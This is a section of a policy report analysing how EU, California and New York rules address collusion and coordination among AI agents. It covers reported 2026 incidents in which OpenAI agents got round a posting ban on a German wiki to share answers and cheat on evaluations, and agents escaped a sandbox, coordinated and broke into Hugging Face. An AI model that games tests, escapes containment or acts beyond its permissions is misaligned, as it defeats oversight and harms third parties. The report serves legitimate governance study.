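Mitigations under Measure 5.1 must be appropriate and sufficiently robust, but the provider chooses them. Techniques for safe ecosystems of agents are only one of eight kinds of example, so no provider has to use them. These techniques would not be enough to stop price-fixing, because two agents with verified identities can still agree on a high price over an approved protocol. Their main benefit is that an investigator could find out afterwards which agents took part. Training the model to refuse such agreements is a more direct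 remedy. It would be covered by another of the eight examples, changing a model's behaviour in the interests of safety, but the code does not specify how the model should behave toward other agents.

The provider must send the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market, though some cases allow a short extension. Under Measure 7.1, the report must describe the model's propensities in general terms and explain how the provider expects people to use the model, including to oversee or evaluate other models. The AI Office would then know when one copy of a model is checking another, an arrangement that collusion would defeat. The provider must also supply its model specification, including the principles the model should follow and the topics on which it should refuse instructions. The office will therefore see any rule the specification contains about other agents, but Measure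 7.1 does not oblige the provider to write one.

Measure 7.2 calls for the provider to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and to state the conditions under which they would no longer be. Under Measure 7.3, the provider must report its assumptions about how others will build the model into their systems, the limitations of its mitigations, and all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. A provider that had tested for collusion as part of a systemic risk would therefore have to report the result even if it was unwelcome. These measures do not expressly require a provider that ran no such test to say so.

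### Reading the code by its purpose

How much these gaps matter depends on how the AI Office reads the text. Samwald and colleagues call for a purposive interpretation, reading each measure in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) illustrates such a reading. It covers a different part of the code, on who within a company is responsible for risk, but its methods are general. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose. It also applies the EU law principles that burdens should be proportionate and that a provision should have practical effect.

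On collusion, the ordinary meaning of the text favours the provider, because "potential", "may" and "examples" do not impose an obligation. The surrounding text gives the AI Office more support. Under the glossary, a list that follows "including", or a variant of it, is the minimum that a term covers, and the list of propensities follows "include". One could therefore argue that a provider must address collusion and conflict wherever the code requires it to describe propensities, as Measure 7.1 does. This argument is not conclusive, because the appendix offers the list only for identifying risks.

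The office has a stronger argument in the definition of "state of the art", which the glossary places at the forefront of research, beyond the best practice that providers already accept. A company could not defend testing one agent in isolation just because its competitors do the same. If researchers had a sound method for testing groups of agents, and groups mattered to the risk being assessed, the provider would be expected to use a method at least as good. The strength of this standard therefore depends on the quality of the available experiments.

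A purposive reading also has limits. Where Appendix 1 is in doubt, the code refers readers to the Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes a disputed requirement that a risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. In the statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs asked the Commission to read that phrase narrowly and declare that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. On that reading, the obligations would probably not cover collusion that any simple pricing program could manage.

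The drafting history suggests that the experts knew agents might need more attention. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) raised the possibility of additional measures for certain models used in agentic systems, but the final chapter has no such set of measures. The draft's preamble also stated that the absence of a specific measure does not relieve a provider of its responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The final chapter omits that sentence, although its warning that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance has a similar effect.

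Other changes made the code shorter and less prescriptive. The third draft contained 16 commitments on safety and security, and the final chapter has ten. The chairs also told readers of the draft not to expect key performance indicators in the final version. Such indicators might have included something like a maximum rate of collusion in a standard test. The same draft set out the principle that providers should clearly understand how to meet each measure, but the final text falls short of that principle on interaction between agents.

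The code's lists alone would put it on the second step of the four-step scale, where a text names interaction as a risk. Its procedure takes it to the third step when a provider's own product makes agents work together, or when interaction is a relevant source of a risk that qualifies as systemic. The code does not reach the fourth step.

### Whether naming the risk makes a difference

Opinions on the code differ mainly over how much these mentions will achieve. Soon after the code was published, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) called it "a promising start" in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*. They saw it as the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of agents interacting, and valued its link to a binding law. Both work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the survey by Hammond and colleagues and has long wanted regulators to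 take up the subject.

They consider the code insufficient. They compare agents to ships, which can sail safely among strangers because they broadcast their identity, position and speed and because maritime law sets out how states must cooperate. Agents would need something similar, such as unique identifiers, public registries and a central place to report incidents. A model provider can build little of this alone. Ships also follow rules for avoiding collisions, and the code has no equivalent for agents.

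Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, likewise treats the code as a foundation. She wrote the brief as a fellow at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, while working on responsible AI at Microsoft, which signed the code. She reads the code rather generously, saying that it lists collusion and miscoordination as propensities "requiring evaluation" and requires mitigations that include techniques for safe ecosystems of agents. The code lists the propensities only as potential sources of risk and the techniques only as an example of a mitigation.

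Her main criticism is that a propensity test measures tendencies within one model and cannot detect dynamics that exist only when models interact. She cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt that combined two older models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. The pair produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. As its title indicates, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* concerns people who deliberately combine models. The study is good evidence that testing models separately can miss a danger, but it does not show that models left to themselves tend to collude.

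The criticism is also less damaging to the code than it first appears. A provider can measure a model's propensity to collude by placing it among other agents and counting how often it colludes, which is still a test of one model's behaviour. Nugteren accepts that no provider can test every combination. She suggests testing representative conditions, such as competitive pressure, conflicting instructions and partners with different objectives.

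Two of her nine recommendations would close gaps in the procedure. One would require interaction tests wherever a model will foreseeably work among other agents, including trials that combine models from several providers. The other would require providers to document how their models behave under competitive and cooperative pressure and to state explicitly where they have not tested this. The second would take little effort, and providers would no longer benefit from not testing. She would divide the work according to what each company can see, so model providers would document known properties while system providers and deployers would test in their own settings.

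These proposals would put the code firmly on the third step but not take it to the fourth. Nugteren comes closest to a rule of conduct when she proposes templates that deployers could use, when buying agents, to specify how the agents must behave. Such a contract would bind the seller to the buyer, and the owners of other agents would have no say in it. She also doubts that the AI Act should deal with everything, and would leave some cartel-like collusion to competition law.

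A sceptic could reply that naming a risk changes little. Collusion is one of 37 entries in the list of possible sources of risk. Without breaking any identifiable rule, a busy compliance team could write a paragraph on it, conclude that the evidence is thin and turn to the four specified risks, which the code requires companies to assess.

Public information about work under the code gives this view some support. The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. The European Commission mentions no work on interaction in its description of the group. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the safety topics were how to monitor models after release and when a provider may relax its standards because a competitor has released something unsafe. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*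 (2026) and Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) both describe this agenda without mentioning collusion or conflict between agents, though the group may have discussed them at other meetings.

The monitoring discussion could still be relevant. According to CADE, the AI Office explained how data on real use can complement tests before release. Measure 3.5 requires a provider that offers its own AI systems to monitor its model within those systems. A provider may first see its agents dealing with other companies' agents in the records from those systems. A material change in how people use a model is also a ground for updating the report on it.

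The entries in Appendix 1.3 make it hard for a signatory to claim later that nobody could have foreseen collusion, and they give the AI Office text to cite when it asks what the company did about it. The entries will not change a model's behaviour by themselves, so their value depends largely on whether the office asks.

The independent scientific panel that advises the office on general-purpose models has not so far made interaction between agents a separate area of work. It discussed the scope of its initial work at a meeting on 23 November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* divides that work into evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and socio-technical risks, weapons risks, and loss of control. All but evaluations largely follow the four specified risks. Interaction between agents could come up under several of these areas, and the office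 also invited members to propose further topics.

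## The EU's response to the 2026 incidents with groups of OpenAI agents

In 2026, two groups of OpenAI agents each coordinated in ways the company had not intended. One group spent weeks sharing test answers on a German website, and the other broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The European Commission responded with several requests for information. By early December it was preparing formal proceedings but had not opened any. Its publicly known questions cover containment, testing, monitoring and the number of incidents, but hardly address the coordination between the agents.

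### What the agents did

The first incident took place on DseWiki, a largely dormant wiki for German software developers. According to Infobae, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used it from 11 May to 2 July 2026 to store results, share links and answers, and leave hints for agents that would arrive later. Four researchers who investigated the site attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents. The Brussels Times reports about 18,000 messages, but the two counts may not measure the same thing.

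The agents were allowed to read the site but not to post on it, and they got past that restriction. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* that they shared tips on how to cheat on tasks that OpenAI was using to evaluate them. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. The company regarded it as a case of misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow human intentions, and as similar to cases it had already disclosed. It argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour, and it did not say when it had found out. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

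The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off some safety filters to measure the models' full ability, and meant to keep them inside a sandbox, an isolated test environment. They escaped to the internet and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own. According to OpenAI, the models inferred that Hugging Face probably held the solutions to their test and went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". OpenAI said it had neither instructed nor foreseen this.

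Accounts of the scale vary here too. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, mentions more than 17,000 recorded events and identifies two of the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) says more than 700 agents worked together, while some press reports mention only one. According to Nolan, the agents used one of OpenAI's own file-sharing services as a message board, where they worked out how to cheat on the test and attack Hugging Face.

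In both cases one company ran all the agents, so it had the authority to change or stop any of them. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. The Commission has dealt with OpenAI and Anthropic together since then.

### Whether OpenAI had to report them

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, treats an incident or malfunction of an AI system as serious if it leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of four kinds of harm:

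- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- the infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Under the definition, even alarming behaviour by an agent is not a serious incident until it leads to one of these harms.

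The Act sets no number of days for a report. Press accounts sometimes attribute fixed deadlines to Article 55, but they come from Measure 9.3 of the code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes how they vary with the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
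| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. Providers may submit an incomplete first report if they record what is missing.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The break-in fits the code's five-day category well because it was a cyberattack on another company's working systems. However, a cybersecurity breach is not itself one of the four harms in the Act, and a voluntary code cannot add a fifth, so the breach would have to lead to one of the four, at least indirectly. It could plausibly have led to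 two. One is property damage, since the intruders obtained internal datasets and credentials and repairing the damage costs money, although it is unclear whether data counts as property. If they also reached personal data, the incident could involve obligations that protect a fundamental right. Hugging Face was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data when it disclosed the incident.

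OpenAI may well have reported in time. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) describes Reuters reporting that the company did not realise its models were responsible until nearly a week after the breach. That week does not count towards the code's reporting deadline, but it raises doubts about how closely OpenAI was monitoring its tests. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before the incidents became public, but gave no exact dates, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

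If several hundred agents escaped a test, found an abandoned website and exchanged answers there without damaging anything else, their developer would not have to report the incident, because it would have caused none of the four harms. Yet the agents would have shown much the same propensities as those that attacked Hugging Face.

The German wiki came close to being that case. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, compares the incident with the definition and finds that it hardly fits. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, and clutter on a dormant wiki falls far short of serious harm to property. Hennis writes for a training company, so the article is not a strong legal authority, but its argument follows the text of the definition closely.

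OpenAI nevertheless sent the Commission an incident report about the wiki. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when it had received the report or which provision the report came under. Hennis suggests that OpenAI had reason to report generously, since it had just promised to disclose more, and under the code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies can also report incidents voluntarily, so the filing does not settle whether the duty applied.

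Soon afterwards, OpenAI chose not to file a formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", as a Commission spokesperson confirmed. The AI Office nevertheless knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) said that companies still decided how, when and what to report.

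Hennis points out that the code also covers "near misses", a term that does not appear in the Act. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and a near miss can require them to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model. One monitoring method the code suggests, watching public forums, might have revealed the activity on the wiki. But signatories do not have to file a separate report on a near miss, so the AI Office would learn of one mainly through a report on a related serious incident or through the paperwork for a model.

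### The exemption for research and testing

All of this assumes that the Act applied to the tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on AI systems or models before they go on the market or into service. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the two companies' cases raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), lawyers argue that the exemption places testing outside the Act.

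The plain wording of Article 2(8) supports the lawyers, because OpenAI was evaluating its models and an evaluation is testing. The exemption is also sensible, since it lets developers experiment without first meeting every requirement for a finished product. If it covers these tests, OpenAI had no duty to report what happened in them and did so voluntarily.

The Commission takes a different view. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in October that the Act's rules cover the life cycle of models, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The best support for this is Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models as well as from their release and use. If a provider's duties began only at release, the word "development" would add very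 little to this requirement. The lawyers could reply that the word still adds something, because a flaw introduced during development can cause harm after release.

Article 2(8) has its own exception for "testing in real world conditions". That exception does not seem to apply here, even though Hugging Face's servers were real. The Act uses the phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its models inside a laboratory.

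A better argument is that the exemption ends once a model is on the market, and one of the two models OpenAI was testing, GPT-5.6 Sol, had apparently been released. OpenAI might answer that it never sold the version with reduced safeguards, but it would still find it harder to claim the exemption for Sol than for the unreleased model.

The Commission may not need to show that the tests themselves fell under the Act. Bloomberg's sources for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that theory, OpenAI breached the Act by failing to anticipate what its models might do. It already had models on the market and a continuing duty to assess their risks, and the escape would be evidence that it had assessed them badly. This seems to be the Commission's best case, though it is weaker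 for a risk that only the unreleased model posed.

The Commission also has a practical reason to resist a broad exemption. Developers remove safeguards from their most capable models to test them, so a model may be at its most dangerous before anyone can buy it. A court could accept this argument and still find that the legislators had chosen to exempt testing.

### From briefings to planned proceedings

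OpenAI's duties under Article 55 already applied when the incidents happened, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission could fine a company for a breach that ended before then, but a breach such as a late report or an inadequate risk assessment could have continued past that date.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety and security. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Neither set was specifically about the incidents.

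OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to the Euronews report that Constantin summarises. On 9 October, Virkkunen described the Office's first requests to its scientific panel. One subject was whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot escape.

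The Office sent further questions to the two companies on 6 November. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She said the companies had been submitting incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said, ECO reports, that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If so, they can report only the incidents that their monitoring detects.

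KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the companies replied on 24 November and that the Commission had asked how they had changed their risk assessments since the incidents. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

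### Incidents that several systems cause together

Article 73 of the Act sets a second reporting duty, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. It would not have applied to the OpenAI incidents, because agents under internal evaluation are not high-risk systems on the market. However, the Commission's draft guidance on the article gives some idea of how officials imagine an incident.

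The Commission published that draft on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that a single system and a single occurrence lie behind each incident. When several systems react to one another, each may work as designed while the group causes harm. The paper's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading systems responded to one another and share prices fell by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. Looking for a single faulty system or decisive event would be pointless in that case.

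They want the guidelines to state that unexpected behaviour can arise from interaction between AI systems, and to cover harm that builds up over many occurrences. They also want a way for outsiders, including users, researchers and whistleblowers, to report incidents. The wiki affair seems to strengthen the case for outside reporting, because outside researchers documented the agents' activity and the public learned of it from the press.

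The criticism of the draft is fair, but part of the problem lies in the Act. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also cite the price rises at German petrol stations. Higher petrol prices are not obviously among the four harms in Article 3(49), and a pricing program is not usually a high-risk system, so better guidelines could not bring such a case under Article 73. But the Act's test for causation is already fairly broad, because a system need only lead to the harm "indirectly". The guidelines could confirm that contributing to a harm is enough.

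The Commission does not appear to have published its final guidance on reporting serious AI incidents by early December 2026, so there is no sign that it has accepted the criticism. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) covered the draft when Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, which makes the guidance less urgent.

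The Commission addresses groups of agents in another draft, its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. According to Mondaq's *Commission Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-risk AI Systems*, the guidelines would treat several agents as one system if they coordinate linked actions that serve a high-risk purpose. This is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a product into parts. It would not cover separate trading systems like those in the flash crash.

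### Which rule the coordination broke

If DseWiki had allowed the agents to post, they would have passed one another the same answers, and the exchange itself would have broken no rule in the Act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also broke no rule in the Act while they were still making plans on OpenAI's own file-sharing service. The break-in would be a crime if a person did it, but even then the law is an awkward fit for agents. Weil observes that the main American computer-crime statute covers people who "intentionally" gain access without authorisation, which is language written for humans.

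The code comes closest to covering the agents' coordination. They worked together against their developer's intentions, which is a form of collusion, so OpenAI had to consider this kind of behaviour when assessing risks such as loss of control. But the AI Office could object only to a poor assessment, not to the collusion itself.

A provider could also breach the duty to evaluate models in Article 55(1)(a), though less obviously. When agents share answers, a test no longer measures what each can do alone, and their scores may be too high. A provider that relied on such scores might not be evaluating its model properly. Here too the breach would be the provider's use of a bad test, so a provider that noticed the cheating and discarded the results would have complied.

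OpenAI's own model specification covered some of what happened. Weil writes that the models pursued the goal OpenAI had set them by unlawful means that violated the specification. However, that judgement concerns the break-in. OpenAI also wrote the specification and can change it.

A conduct requirement for this situation might read: "An agent under evaluation must not exchange answers with other agents, except through a channel that its developer has approved and records." The developer would be responsible for meeting the requirement and would face a penalty for a breach. OpenAI would have been in breach as soon as one agent passed an answer to another on the wiki, which may have been as early as 11 May, and nobody would have needed to show serious harm. If developers also had to report breaches, the AI Office could have started asking about coordination between OpenAI's agents weeks before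 the attack on Hugging Face. This would work only if the requirement applied to tests before release, whatever Article 2(8) means for the rest of the Act.

It is less certain that the rule would have prevented anything. The agents had already ignored a restriction on posting, so another instruction might not have stopped them. To be effective, the rule would have had to give OpenAI a reason to train its models against such exchanges and to look for them during tests. It would also have had to specify whether the 14,666 edits counted as one breach or many.

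The wording would also need care, because a company that assigns a job to a team of agents wants them to share what they find. The exchanges on the wiki were wrong mainly because OpenAI had not allowed them. A rule based on the developer's approval can distinguish these cases when one developer runs every agent. When the agents have different owners, approval is not a safe test, since two sellers might both approve of their agents agreeing on a price.

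## California's and New York's frontier AI laws

California and New York have laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Neither law specifies how AI agents must treat one another, but if a developer included such a rule in its framework, the state could penalise the company for breaking it. A third law, California's AB 316, applies to lawsuits over harm that an AI system has caused.

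### Whom the two laws bind

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually known by its bill number, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to that bill.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so of the two state laws, only California's is in force in December 2026.

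The two laws cover the same models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York's original bill set a threshold of 10^26 training operations and a training cost above $100 million, but the final version adopts California's definition. That definition uses only the computing threshold, which is ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, which in New York means those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Neither law would normally apply to a start-up that builds agents on another company's model, even if those agents caused harm.

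Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties under the California law. A developer must publish its framework, post a report before it releases a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents to the same office. The assessments include risks from the developer's internal use of its models, so there is less need in California than in the EU to argue over whether the law applies to a model before release.

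*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind this design. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them choose their own risk practices and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The resulting evidence is meant to inform later and perhaps stricter laws.

### One developer's model and a single incident

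SB 53 requires developers to assess "catastrophic risk" and report any "critical safety incident," so the definitions of these terms largely determine what the law covers. A catastrophic risk must involve very large harm from a single incident tied to one developer's model.

Suppose that agents from ten companies buy and sell goods for their users and settle into a habit of keeping prices high. Over a year, buyers overpay by $20 on each of 100 million sales, losing $2 billion in total. Most people would call that loss catastrophic if a cyberattack had caused it. But it consists of separate overcharges, each trivial, and didn't happen on any single day.

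A lawyer could argue that the year's sales were one incident because they had a common cause, such as a software update that made one company's agents start colluding everywhere at once. That argument might work for the update, but it is much less convincing if the ten companies' agents gradually started colluding separately, because then only the total would connect the sales. If adding up small losses were enough, the words "single incident" would exclude almost nothing.

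The tie to one developer's model is a smaller obstacle, since a model can contribute to a harm without being its only cause. Still, each of the ten companies could say that its agents took part in only some of the sales and that it could not assess the rest. The number of agents matters little by itself, since people treat the attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents as one incident. The "flash crash" of 2010, which took minutes, would also look like a single incident, though a similar crash today would have to meet the rest of the definition.

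Harm that builds up through many small interactions between AI agents probably falls outside SB 53, however large the total. Those interactions could matter to a developer's assessment if they were a plausible route to one big disaster, such as by helping agents escape their developer's control, but SB 53 does not require the developer to look for that route.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives loss of control and malicious misuse as examples, and says that developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours in urgent cases. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents in the Hugging Face attack, but the state said that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).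 Evidently, losing control of a model is not enough without some further harm or danger. Agents swapping test answers on an old wiki would be even less likely to qualify than an attack on a company over a few days.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the bill that Newsom vetoed, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law. In August 2026 it proposed that California amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Such monitoring might well have caught OpenAI's own agents coordinating, but it would not address agents from different companies that meet after release.

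SB 53 is on the first step of the four-step scale. Unlike the EU code, it does not name collusion, conflict or miscoordination between AI systems. It also does not require any test with more than one agent.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 legally binds large developers to frameworks whose substance they mostly supply themselves. According to the bill summary on the CalMatters website, a large developer must write, implement and publish a framework. The law penalises a developer that departs from it. Fisher Phillips lists what the framework has to describe, including risk thresholds, mitigations, governance and the protection of model weights.

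If a developer's framework contained the sentence "Our agents will not agree on prices with other companies' agents," that would be a conduct requirement as this report defines it, and it would put the developer on the fourth step. The sentence specifies who has the duty and what behaviour it requires, and SB 53 would supply the consequence. "We want our models to be good partners to other agents" would not qualify, because nobody could say whether a given act complied.

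Nothing requires a developer to promise in its framework that its agents will not collude, and SB 53 gives developers some reason not to. A company that made this promise would risk a penalty if its agents colluded in one sale out of a thousand, while a competitor whose framework did not mention collusion would risk nothing under SB 53 even if its agents colluded in one sale out of ten. A developer can also revise its framework, so a clear promise may not last.

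Whether SB 53 covers a promise also depends on the promise's subject and where it appears. The law is about catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that a promise about ordinary pricing is not part of the framework the law requires, even if both are in the same document. That argument would be stronger if the promise appeared only in a model specification that the framework did not incorporate. A promise not to let agents help one another evade monitoring would more likely be covered, because it concerns loss of control.

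The duty to address outside standards might lead a developer to make a promise about how its agents treat other agents. The framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a recognised standard for dealings between agents existed, the developer would have to describe its approach to that standard. But describing an approach to a standard is a weaker duty than following it, and a developer could presumably explain why it had adopted only part.

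Someone also has to check whether developers keep their published promises. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. They regulate who may carry out audits but do not require developers to commission one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. He also convened a group of experts to recommend how the state could strengthen its existing AI safety laws. Illinois has gone further with a 2026 law that requires third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An outside auditor would be more likely than a government office to find that a company's agents had been breaking a published promise in small ways for months.

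California already tries to hold developers to their statements by other means. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint describes coordinated action by hundreds of agents, but it faults OpenAI for how the company tested its models and what it told people about them.

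After California sued OpenAI, a company spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state was singling OpenAI out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled yet.

The suit asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated the attack as one violation, each defendant would owe $2,500. If it counted one violation for each of the about 700 agents, each defendant would owe about $1.75 million. Either amount would be small for OpenAI, and the court orders Bonta wants, including one to give up profits, are probably the more serious threat.

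### What New York does differently

New York's law uses the same mechanism in plainer words. Large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, as Davis Polk summarises it. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A promise about conduct toward other agents would thus be enforceable from January 2027, but a developer could again avoid the risk of penalties by not making such a promise. Because the amendments replaced much of New York's text with California's, New York's law probably has the same difficulty with harm that accumulates between companies' agents.

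The two laws differ most in their regulator. New York's amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules as well as enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it should know that firms that look sound individually can still cause one another to fail.

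A department rule requiring every framework to explain how the developer tests its model among other agents would fit a transparency law fairly well, and it would move New York from the first step to the third. A rule telling developers how their agents must behave would be harder to defend. Hochul objected to the original bill because it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and developers would surely quote her if the department tried to restore such obligations by regulation. The RAISE Act stays on the first step until the department makes one of these rules.

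### AB 316 and harm that three companies share

SB 53 and the RAISE Act set out developers' duties to the state, while AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, limits the defences they can use when sued for harm. Any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The rule applies to companies and models of any size.

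AB 316 removes only one defence. A defendant can still contest causation or argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. AGORA, a database of AI laws, notes in its summary that a defendant can also bring evidence that other people or companies were at fault. The law creates no new duty of care. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill starts from the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, which a plaintiff will often have to prove.

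Srinivasan argues that all this presupposes one system with an identifiable developer. When agents from three companies cause harm together, she writes, AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence. The text seems to deny it to all three, since each developed or used an AI that the plaintiff blames. The real gap is that each company can still rely on evidence of shared fault, which the law allows.

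Older legal doctrines are of limited help. Product liability rules for manufacturers that assemble parts from several suppliers are written for cases where somebody chose the parts, but here one agent picked the others while it was working. Employers are liable for what their staff do on their behalf, but it is hard to say on whose behalf the third agent acted when no person authorised the delegation. Courts can also hold several wrongdoers liable for one harm, but Srinivasan points out that they need to know what each contributed, and most systems keep no adequate record of what passed between the agents.

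She suggests three ways in which a legislature could divide the liability. Say the victim loses $900,000 and the court puts 50% of the fault on company X, whose agent organised the work, 30% on company Y and 20% on company Z, which has since gone bankrupt:

| Rule | What happens to the victim's claim |
|---|---|
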